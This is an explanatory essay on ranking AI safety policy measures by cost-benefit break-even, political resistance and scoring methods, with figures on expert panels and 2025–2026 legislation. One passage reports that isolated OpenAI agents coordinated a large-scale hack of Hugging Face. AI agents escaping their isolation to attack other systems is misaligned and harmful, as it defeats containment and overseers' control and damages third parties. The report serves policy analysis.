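In 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, which had to be repaired by hand. Jackson cites estimates that the outage cost American firms more than $5 billion, and firms worldwide about $13 billion. Suppose the US government is considering a $100 million-a-year programme to prevent an AI accident of that size. Dividing $100 million by $5 billion gives 0.02, so the programme breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of the accident by two percentage points. If the government also counts losses abroad, a reduction of about 0.8 points is enough.

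Officials can then ask whether a reduction of two percentage points is plausible. If they put the annual chance of such an accident at 10%, the programme has to remove a fifth of the risk, which a good one might do. If they put it at 1%, even removing the whole risk would not justify the programme on American losses alone, so they don't need to forecast how well it would work.

The dollar value of the harm often matters more than anything else in the calculation. The $100 million programme could never pay for itself by preventing one $50 million incident a year, but it could by preventing two or more. *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, an October 2025 report by Jackson and his colleague David Frelinger, describes plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. RAND describes the report as exploring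 what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

RAND applied the method to a specific policy in March 2026, in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to the summary on Society Speaks (2026), a public discussion site, the report examines whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

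How much a programme on that scale must reduce risk to break even depends heavily on the assumed size of the disaster. If it costs $10 billion, it must cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by ten percentage points. For a disaster that kills a million people, each valued at the $10 million that American regulators generally use, a cut of a tenth of a point is enough. Both disasters count as catastrophic in the Delphi study, whose experts expected a whole package of mitigations to cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by about ten points. The programme would therefore have to achieve as large a cut as the entire package for the smaller disaster, but only a hundredth of that for the larger one. If the research also made AI products $4 billion more valuable, the reduction in risk would have to justify only the remaining $6 billion.

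### How much a country should be willing to spend

Multiplying the number of deaths a safeguard is expected to prevent by the value of preventing each one gives the most it is worth spending on that safeguard. In the high-risk scenario that Williams and colleagues studied, for example, the two biosecurity safeguards would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year. At $10 million per death, they would be worth about $8.5 billion a year.

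Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes this calculation for the United States. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's annual output per person, which Gilson gives as about $86,000. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of output per person. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment".

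That condition matters a great deal, because the $100,000 is the value of removing the 1% risk entirely. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, the most worth paying would be $10,000 per person, or about 0.6% of GDP a year. Jones therefore built a model in which effectiveness and other unknowns vary. In 10 million simulations, Gilson reports, the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but in about a third of them it was zero because the risk was negligible or the spending wouldn't work. A government would want to find out whether it is in one of those cases before spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

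Jones supports his figures by pointing to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows that a rich country will make large sacrifices to avoid deaths, but not that it would pay the full $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, while 4% of today's output per person is about $3,400.

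*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a higher figure by a different method. It compares a future in which advanced AI might destroy humanity with one in which a good outcome is certain but society gives up part of its consumption every year, forever. It finds that even if the risk is near 1%, the low end of AI experts' estimates, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption. The paper infers that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". That may well be true, but the calculation alone can't establish it, because no real measure guarantees a good outcome. Real measures reduce the risk only partly and by an uncertain amount, and their value depends on that amount.

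A common objection to Jones's argument is that there are much cheaper ways to save lives. Some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than $10 million. On this view, anyone who reasons consistently about cost-effectiveness would fund those charities first.

However, the comparison treats Jones's $10 million as the cost of saving a life, when it is the most that saving a life is worth paying for. The actual cost could be far lower. Suppose the United States spent $310 billion a year, about 1% of its GDP, for 20 years and removed a 1% risk of human extinction. It would have spent $6.2 trillion to save 3.4 million American lives in expectation, or about $1.8 million each. If we count all 8 billion people alive, the cost falls to roughly $78,000 a life. That is still more than 15 times what the charities need to save a life, so the objection holds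 for a donor who can give anywhere and cares only about people alive today. Such a donor should hold AI safety to the charities' cost per life. To meet that standard, a $10 billion programme would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.025 percentage points, saving two million lives in expectation.

Governments, by contrast, already pay up to $10 million per life saved for road safety and clean air, so refusing protection from AI at $1.8 million would be inconsistent. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument doesn't rely on longtermism, the view that the fate of far-future generations matters enormously. They think the longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy because it would justify extreme sacrifices by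 people alive now. Jones likewise finds that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of his scenarios without placing any value on future generations.

### Why break-even doesn't rank measures

A measure with a lower break-even point can still be far less valuable. Suppose measure A costs $10 million and might prevent a $10 billion accident, while measure B costs $1 billion and might prevent a $100 billion one. A breaks even if it cuts the risk of its accident by 0.1 percentage points, and B breaks even at one point. If A actually achieves 0.11 points and B achieves five, A gains $1 million after costs and B gains $4 billion. To rank them, a funder needs to forecast how much each would reduce risk, which break-even analysis was meant to avoid, and then compare the benefits with the costs, for example as a ratio.

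Nearly every measure against extinction risk can pass a cost-benefit test. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $10 million project breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by three in a billion. No one can distinguish a project that lowers the risk by that much from one that has no effect or slightly raises it. A funder choosing two of 200 proposals could therefore find that all 200 pass and still not know which to fund.

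## Resistance: who would oppose a measure, and how much that matters

A measure can be cheap and effective but still unlikely to be adopted. In the imaginary foundation's table, planning for an international slowdown would have ranked first if not for resistance.

### What counts as resistance

A resistance score rates how strongly the people who must adopt or accept a measure would oppose it. This is separate from technical feasibility, which is whether anyone could carry out the measure if everyone involved wanted it. Nobody can yet prove that a large AI model will never deceive its users, so a law requiring such proof would fail even with unanimous support. By contrast, every AI company could delay its next model by a year, but hardly any would agree to. The experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought nearly all measures were technically feasible, so opposition is probably the bigger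 obstacle for most of them.

Cost is what a measure uses up, whether or not anyone objects. Taxpayers will barely notice a $10 million research grant, but a small company might fight hard against a rule that costs it $10 million.

Resistance is also different from undesirability, although opponents usually call a measure a bad idea. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly says the risks from the most advanced models are "speculative and remote" for the moment, but that the consequences could be catastrophic. A legislator who votes against a safety law because the risk seems remote doubts the law's benefit. Raters should lower the benefit score only if they share that doubt. Otherwise, they should count the vote as resistance.

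### Who can block a measure

Who opposes a measure depends on whom it targets. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes seven possible targets, from chip designers and cloud providers to AI developers and end users. Developers can turn down a voluntary standard or lobby against a compulsory one. Their staff can ignore a rule that slows them down, or leave for a company without it. Users can switch to a less restricted model. Other governments can refuse to sign a treaty.

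Legislators can leave a bill in committee, and if they pass it, a governor can still veto it or a court can block it. Curl and Rozenshtein report that Virginia's governor vetoed a bill against discriminatory AI, and that federal courts blocked laws in Hawaii and California on AI-generated election fakes.

Some opponents of a safety law want a stronger one. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that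 a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Counting all this opposition as resistance to audits would be a mistake, because many of these critics objected to the freeze.

When several groups matter, raters need to know whether each can stop the measure alone. A slowdown treaty would need both the United States and China. If each has a 30% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the chance that both agree is 9%. If China is 80% likely to agree once the United States has, the chance rises to 24%. Any one of several groups could bring about outside audits. If Congress has a 10% chance of requiring them, a large state has a 40% chance of doing so, and big customers have a 30% chance of insisting on them, the chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7), or about 62%, assuming they are independent. Averaging the groups' resistance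 scores would make the treaty look too easy and the audits too hard.

### A penalty or a probability

A ranking can treat resistance as a penalty, as the foundation's table did, or as a probability of adoption that multiplies the benefit. With invented figures, and leaving cost aside, the two methods give opposite rankings:

| Measure | Benefit score minus resistance score | Risk reduction times chance of adoption |
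|---|---|---|
| International treaty | 5 − 5 = 0 | 10 points × 10% = 1 point |
| Staff hotline at AI companies | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.5 points × 90% = 0.45 points |

The penalty favours the hotline because a five-point scale can't show that the treaty would reduce risk 20 times as much. It also can't distinguish a measure with a 10% chance of adoption from one with no chance if both score 5 for resistance.

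Probabilities are better, but they take more work. Raters have to specify a date, how much campaigning they assume and which version of the measure they mean, since legislatures often pass weakened versions. If the treaty has a 10% chance of adoption in full, which would cut risk by 10 points, and a 30% chance of adoption in a weak form that cuts risk by 1 point, its expected benefit is 1.3 points.

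The probability of adoption should multiply the cost of carrying out a measure as well as the benefit, because that cost arises only if the measure is adopted. The cost of campaigning is spent either way. If *p* is the chance of adoption, *B* the value of the benefit, *C* the cost of carrying out the measure and *E* the cost of campaigning for it, the expected net value is *p* × (*B* − *C*) − *E*. Suppose a law would bring benefits worth $4 billion at a cost of $1 billion, and a $50 million campaign would give it a 10% chance of passing. Its expected net value is 10% of $3 billion, minus $50 million, which is $250 million. The foundation's table subtracts the full cost of every measure, however unlikely its adoption.

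### Counting lost profit twice

Companies often resist a measure because it would cost them money, so subtracting both cost and resistance from benefit can count the same loss twice. For example, a rater gives the outside audit whose delay costs the developer $420 million a 4 for cost because of the lost profit, and a 4 for resistance because the developer would lobby to protect that profit. With a benefit of 4, the audit's total is −4.

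That total is wrong for a parliament with the votes to impose the audit, because the developer loses the money only once. It is also wrong for a campaigner who may fail, because the developer's lobbying makes both the audit and the $420 million loss less likely. The formula with *p* is correct in both cases.

A funder who has to subtract cost and resistance from benefit can ask whether the developer would still object if someone reimbursed it for lost sales. The resistance score should include only the objections that would remain, such as a fear that auditors would leak the developer's methods.

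When raters estimate the chance that a measure will be adopted, they should count all opposition, whatever the reason. A developer will fight over its whole loss, so a government should use the full $420 million in that estimate but include only society's share of the loss in the measure's cost.

### What two expert panels expected

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) is a RAND study of which legal measures experts consider both desirable and achievable in the United States. In three rounds of a Delphi study in January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures meant to make catastrophes such as AI-assisted bioweapons attacks or a loss of human control less likely.

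The experts were uncertain whether most categories were desirable or feasible, and by the last round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the two most promising categories. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what were among the least promising. The experts also thought the federal government unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that decision-makers concentrate on what can be done without such measures, such as disclosure programmes and "safe harbours", which protect researchers from legal action when they test AI systems for flaws.

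Audits did far better in the survey by Uuk and colleagues than with the RAND panel. Experts in the Uuk survey had to assume that the law already required each measure, while the RAND panel had to consider whether anyone would pass such a law. The comparison is rough because the experts and questions differed, but it suggests that much of the pessimism about audits concerns the politics of passing a law rather than whether audits work.

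"Promising" is an awkward basis for a resistance score, though, because it combines desirability with feasibility. An expert who thinks mandatory audits would work but never pass would call them unpromising, and so would one who thinks they would pass but do harm. The survey also overlapped with the start of Donald Trump's second presidency, when federal AI policy was changing quickly, which may have affected the answers.

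In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds in mid-2024. They used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreements rather than produce a consensus. The experts rated several statements about the future on two separate five-point scales, one for how likely each statement was and one for how desirable.

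Respondents' views on whether a measure was desirable often differed from their views on whether it was likely, which Ojanen and colleagues call a desirability-probability gap. Robust global governance of AI through treaties or international bodies by the end of the decade was desirable to 86% of respondents, but only 28% thought it likely. Severe restrictions, within a few years, on developing and deploying ever larger models were favoured by 48% and expected by 9%.

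Opposition explains only part of the gap. The experts also worried that democratic lawmaking is slow, and 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up. A treaty that every country wants could still take ten years to negotiate. Raters who used the whole gap as a resistance score would therefore count slowness as opposition, even though campaigning does much less to reduce slowness than to reduce opposition.

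The European experts also seem to contradict the American ones on voluntary measures, because 80% of them disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. One complained that developers in the UK had promised early access to their models for testing and then not provided it. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second, which probably made the panel more favourable to regulation. But the two panels may agree about what is politically feasible. Ojanen and colleagues say that their experts preferred enforceable rules but thought softer, voluntary ones more probable, and the Americans may have chosen voluntary standards because they also thought them more probable.

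### What has happened since

The RAND panel's forecast about comprehensive federal action is nearly two years old. Several prominent events since then concern other governments or the companies, so they can't show whether the panel was right:

| Event | Does it bear on the forecast of federal inaction? |
|---|---|
| State laws on frontier AI, from September 2025 | No, the panel doubted Congress and not the states |
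| Federal AI bills passing committees, summer 2026 | Yes, as a sign of movement, but none is law |
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | No, a different government holds them |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Yes, and it fits the forecast because Congress has not passed it |
| OpenAI's proposal for capability limits, November 2026 | No, it concerns resistance from developers |

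Curl and Rozenshtein report that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Most had little to do with catastrophic risk, but a few did. California's governor signed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which he had requested, had set out principles for such laws three months earlier. New York's governor signed a similar law in December. These laws support the study's suggestion that progress may depend on the states.

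Mandatory audits have advanced further in Congress than the panel's low rating suggests. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

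Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A bill needs only a sponsor to be introduced, so its introduction is weak evidence of how many legislators would vote for it.

The lack of a federal law so far is weak evidence that the panel was right. Suppose an optimist had put the chance of comprehensive federal action within ten years at 50%, and a pessimist at 10%, each spreading the chance evenly over time. The optimist would have seen about an 87% chance of no law in the first two years, and the pessimist about 98%. Those numbers are so close that two years without a law should hardly change anyone's mind. A law passed in 2027 would be much stronger evidence against the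 panel. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients after the Democratic gains in November, predicts more congressional oversight and enforcement, which are easier than legislation.

Resistance can continue after a law passes, as it has in Europe. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The AI Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Yet OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. LawAI thinks legal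 uncertainty about the duty may be part of the reason. The European panel had anticipated this kind of problem, and 84% of its members considered adequate enforcement resources important to keeping the Act effective. If a law has a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of proper enforcement once passed, raters should multiply its benefit by 30%.

Some developers now object less to regulation, at least in public. In 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the obligations the blueprint lists form a sequence, with prerequisites it doesn't state. Companies can accept audits in principle long before anyone can carry them out, so technical feasibility may become the larger problem as resistance falls.

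In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A rater could reasonably lower the resistance score for limits that companies agree on together, but not for limits on one company alone, because the proposal depends on the others joining.

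Voluntary measures, the RAND panel's favourite category, could face more resistance in 2027 than they did in 2025, because companies that expect investigators to hold them to their promises have a reason to promise less. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

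### Whether low scores make themselves true

One objection to scoring resistance is that the scores may be self-fulfilling. A measure's chance of adoption depends partly on what its advocates do, and a low estimate may discourage them. If experts call mandatory audits unrealistic, for example, funders may support something else, leaving nobody to draft the bill, train auditors or persuade doubtful legislators. The next panel would then find audits as unrealistic as before.

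Mandatory audits are a counterexample to the objection that a poor rating discourages support, since they were rated poorly but still found sponsors in both parties. However, the survey came out in March 2026, only three months before the Great American AI Act, so it had little time to discourage anyone. The objection is more plausible for measures with very few advocates, where one foundation's decision could end the work.

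Opposition can also fall suddenly after an incident. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recounts that in 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated a large-scale hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the hack to a bill that House members unveiled in July to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A resistance score from 2025 would have been out of date within weeks of the hack, though the hack has so far changed only what legislators propose and not federal law.

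Campaigning for a measure that opponents are likely to block uses money and people that could reduce risk elsewhere. Suppose $5 million of campaigning would raise a treaty's chance of adoption from 1% to 1.5%, and the treaty would cut risk by 4 percentage points. The expected reduction in risk is 0.02 points. If the same money would raise a disclosure programme's chance of adoption from 40% to 60%, and the programme would cut risk by 0.3 points, the expected reduction is 0.06 points, three times as much. To match that, the treaty campaign would have to raise the chance of adoption by 1.5 points instead of 0.5.

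Some alternatives need no legislation. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) looked for steps that businesses and civil society can take under existing laws and market conditions. For example, large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business.

This reply is right about the price, but it doesn't justify dropping every measure with a low chance of adoption. In the example, the treaty is the worse choice because campaigning barely changes its chance of adoption, not because that chance is only 1%. A funder needs to know the marginal benefit, which a single resistance score doesn't show.

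### Preparing for a political opening

A funder can also prepare a measure now and wait to campaign for it until opposition falls, which is Todd's approach to an international slowdown. IFP, an American think tank, has an "if-then" plan of this kind for the automation of AI research. Policymakers would specify in advance which automated research activities could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. They would wait until AI crossed a threshold before using incentives to move computing power and talent elsewhere, for instance into new applications of existing AI. Companies that would fight a slowdown today have less reason to fight a plan that may never take effect, although they might still argue over the thresholds.

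Suppose preparation costs $1 million and there is a 20% chance of a political opening within five years. If being ready raises the chance of adopting a good treaty during that opening from 10% to 40%, and the treaty would cut risk by 4 points, the expected reduction in risk is 0.2 × 0.3 × 4, or 0.24 points. On these invented figures, preparation reduces risk 12 times as much as the $5 million campaign, at a fifth of the cost. The result depends mostly on the chance of an opening and how much preparation raises the chance of adoption, and nobody has good data on either.

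Preparation is most useful when a measure needs trained people or institutions that take years to develop. Mandatory audits require trained auditors and agreed standards, and funders can pay for work on both while Congress debates. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the federal AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The office could develop the standards before any law requires an audit.

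The next political opening may not suit the measure a funder has prepared. After a hack, legislators turn to containment rules and off-switches, regardless of which risk experts consider largest. A funder worried about engineered pandemics could wait years for an incident that makes DNA screening urgent, and by then it may be too late to prevent the worst incident. For measures like DNA screening, funding a campaign to overcome resistance now may be worth the cost.

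## How scores are combined into a ranking

The rule for combining scores can affect a ranking more than the scores themselves, as four invented measures show. The raters scored each measure from 1 to 10, and cost means the funder's own spending. "Model security" means protecting a trained model from theft, and "pause preparation" means planning an international halt to AI development that countries could verify.

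| Measure | Benefit | Cost | Resistance | Benefit − cost − resistance | 3 × benefit − cost − resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Outside audits | 6 | 4 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Model security | 8 | 8 | 5 | −5 | 11 |
| Pause preparation | 10 | 6 | 10 | −6 | 14 |

### Sums, products, ratios and screens

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight before adding or subtracting it. If *B*, *C* and *R* are the scores for benefit, cost and resistance, the total is

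*w*₁*B* − *w*₂*C* − *w*₃*R*

With every weight set at 1, incident reporting ranks first and pause preparation last. Tripling the weight on benefit reverses the order. Pause preparation takes first place from incident reporting when that weight passes 2, so two board members who set it at 1.9 and 2.1 would fund different measures. A benefit weight of 3, with the others at 1, means that one point of benefit makes up for three points of cost. Nobody can judge whether that is reasonable without knowing what a point of each stands for.

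Adding scores always lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Expected benefit is instead a product, the chance of adoption *p* times the risk reduction *b*, so it is zero for a measure that nobody will adopt, however much it would reduce risk. Dividing expected benefit by the funder's cost *c* gives a benefit-to-cost ratio, *p* × *b* ÷ *c*, which is the expected risk reduction per dollar.

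Screening drops every measure that misses a minimum standard. If the funder requires a benefit of at least 6 and a resistance of at most 5, only audits and model security remain. Audits are cheaper, so they become the third winner from the same scores. Screening is the right rule for real limits, such as a law that forbids a charity to lobby, but most thresholds are arbitrary. If the funder lowers the limit on resistance from 5 to 4, nothing passes. If it instead lowers the minimum benefit from 6 to 4, incident reporting wins.

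### What a rating stands for

Arithmetic on ratings has no fixed meaning because ratings are ordinal. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains this with a standard classification of scales. Temperatures in Celsius have meaningful differences, and weights, distances and probabilities have meaningful ratios too. Ordinal ratings have neither, so their numbers are only labels.

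Suppose measure A rates "medium" for both benefit and ease of adoption, while measure B rates "high" for benefit and "very low" for ease. If the raters code the five possible answers as 1 to 5 and add the two scores, A ranks higher, with 6 to B's 5. If they code them as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, B ranks higher, with 9 to A's 8. Krisper lists both codings as common, and both preserve the order of the answers, which is the only information the raters gave.

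Multiplying scores has the same problem. Suppose one measure is rated "low" on two criteria, and another is rated "very high" on one and "very low" on the other. If the ratings are coded from 1 to 5, the first measure scores 4 and the second scores 5. Coding them from 0 to 4 reverses the order, because the first then scores 1 and the second scores 0.

Short scales also compress large differences. Suppose one measure cuts risk by 0.02 percentage points for $1 million and another cuts it by 2 points for $10 million. If those are the smallest and largest values on the list, the first measure scores 1 for both benefit and cost on a five-point scale, and the second scores 5 for both. Both have a benefit-cost ratio of 1, although the second reduces risk 100 times as much and is 10 times as cost-effective. *A Cautionary Note on the Use of Benefit Metrics for Cost-Effective Conservation* describes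 this problem in land conservation, where a few sites are probably worth far more than the rest, and warns that choosing sites by normalised scores tends to undervalue the best ones.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Many organisations combine ratings with a matrix instead of a formula. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and the colour of each cell shows the priority. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a similar layout for AI, sorting risks by urgency and potential consequences into four typical situations, each with its own response. A funder could sort measures the same way, with benefit on one axis and chance of adoption on the other.

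The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Tony Cox. It shows that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Krisper repeats an example of Cox's that applies an American military standard to fuel leaks. A leak of one ounce five times an hour is rated medium and a leak of ten pounds once a week is rated high, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week.

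Such errors are unavoidable because the cells are rectangular. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that points with equal risk (likelihood times severity) lie on a downward-sloping curve. This curve has to cross the cells' horizontal and vertical edges, so equal risks end up in different cells.

When measures with higher benefit ratings tend to have a lower chance of adoption, a matrix can rank them worse than a coin toss would. Suppose benefit and chance of adoption are each scored from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, because better measures meet more opposition. A matrix that splits each scale at 0.5 gives medium priority to measures that are high on one scale and low priority to those that are low on both. A measure with a benefit of 0.6 and a 0.15 chance of adoption gets medium priority, and its expected benefit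 (the product of the two) is 0.09. One with a benefit of 0.4 and a 0.35 chance gets low priority, but its expected benefit is 0.14. On these assumptions, every medium-priority measure has a lower expected benefit than every low-priority one. AI safety measures may well follow this pattern, since treaties and pauses have the largest potential benefits and face the most resistance.

Cox also set out conditions a matrix must meet to avoid the worst errors. Every risk in the highest category should be larger than every risk in the lowest, a small change should not move a risk directly between the two, and the colours should be consistent at both extremes. Only one pattern for a three-by-three grid with three colours meets all these conditions, and it makes the whole bottom row and left column green, the lowest priority.

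If the likelihood scale has three equal steps, any risk with a probability below a third is rated green, including human extinction. Tenfold steps would separate rare catastrophes better, but if severity also used tenfold steps, two risks in the same cell could still differ up to a hundredfold in expected harm.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Importance, tractability and neglectedness, three criteria popular in effective altruism, can avoid these problems if raters treat them as ratios. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, defines them, calling importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". It builds on a framework from Coefficient Giving.

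- Importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

Multiplying them cancels the middle units:

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Suppose that solving a problem completely would save a million lives, so each percent solved saves 10,000. The field spends $20 million a year, and doubling that would solve 5% of the problem, or 0.05% for each 1% increase in spending. An extra dollar raises spending by 1/200,000 of 1%. Multiplying 10,000 by 0.05 and dividing by 200,000 gives 0.0025 lives per dollar, or $400 a life. If the field already spent $200 million and doubling it would still solve 5%, the cost would be $4,000 a life. The three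 factors need no weights because they multiply to give lives saved per dollar.

Rating the three criteria from 1 to 5 loses most of this information. A problem rated 4, 3 and 5 has a product of 60, but 60 is not a number of lives or dollars, so a donor can't compare it with the cost of anything. The ratings also can't show how much neglectedness varies, because the highest rating is only five times the lowest. 80,000 Hours says the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on fighting factory farming, a ratio of at least 3,000 to 1.

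Loose definitions also lead to double counting. A rater given no definition of "tractability" may score a problem high on it because few people have tried the problem and easy progress remains, then score it high on neglectedness for the same reason. By contrast, a "promise" score, which multiplies only importance by tractability, ignores how much others are already doing unless raters include that under tractability.

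80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where every two extra points mean ten times as much. A problem with $100 million of annual spending gets 6 for neglectedness, and one with $1 million gets 10. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the scores can validly be added. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a gap of four points, which is a hundredfold difference, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call.

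*Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* points out that averaging logarithmic scores disadvantages risky options with a large possible benefit. If a measure is equally likely to cut risk by 0.01 or by 1 percentage point, its expected reduction is 0.505 points. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1 points, about a fifth of that. Raters should therefore average their estimates first and then take the logarithm.

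A recent ranking in AI security uses a similar formula. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts at a workshop to rate the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5, and seven others to rate the effort involved. Two researchers counted the existing efforts on each project. The formula was

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

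The "+1" stands for the new project, which gets an equal share of the credit. Gekker and colleagues recoded the five-point importance ratings as −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to undo the scale's compression, following the wording of the guide they had given the experts. The recoding makes a large difference when experts disagree. A project that everyone rates 4 averages 10, while one that half the experts rate 5 and half rate 3 averages 50.5, although both average 4 on the original scale. They acknowledge that the recoding may amplify extreme ratings.

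The project rated most important, a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, scored 46.89 for importance but only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. An online hub of security guidance had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29, but scored only 8.75 for importance. The researchers counted only two projects in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness.

Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator. This is about 4 for the hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs. Importance varies only about fivefold among the 20 projects with published scores. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore mostly reflects the estimates of effort and existing work, and a funder who doubts those estimates should not rely on it much.

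### Choosing within a budget

The four invented measures look different in natural units. We assume that none would happen without the funder, and that the funder pays whether or not the measure is adopted.

| Measure | Risk reduction if adopted | Chance of adoption | Expected reduction | Cost | Expected reduction per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0.02 points | 90% | 0.018 points | $5 million | 0.36 points |
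| Outside audits | 0.1 points | 50% | 0.05 points | $50 million | 0.10 points |
| Model security | 0.4 points | 50% | 0.20 points | $1,000 million | 0.02 points |
| Pause preparation | 3 points | 2% | 0.06 points | $200 million | 0.03 points |

Benefit scores ranged only from 4 to 10, although the measures' risk reductions differed 150-fold. Subtracting the cost and resistance scores from the benefit score still gave nearly the same ranking as the ratio, with only the last two measures swapped. This is because the benefit and cost scores happen to be roughly logarithmic, with every two points representing a four- to tenfold increase, and subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original quantities. On such a scale, tripling the weight on benefit means cubing the risk reduction. Nobody has a reason to do that, so the board's dispute about weights ends once it knows what the scores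 measure.

With a fixed budget, dividing benefits by cost usually works better than subtracting cost from benefits. *Ranking environmental projects 2* (Pannell Discussions, 2013) makes this its first principle and notes that many formulas in use break it. Suppose a funder with $10 million can buy either one $10 million project with benefits worth $30 million, or ten $1 million projects with benefits worth $10 million each. Subtracting cost ranks the large project first, because its net benefit is $20 million, against $9 million for each small one. Dividing by cost ranks the small projects first, and together they bring $100 million in benefits.

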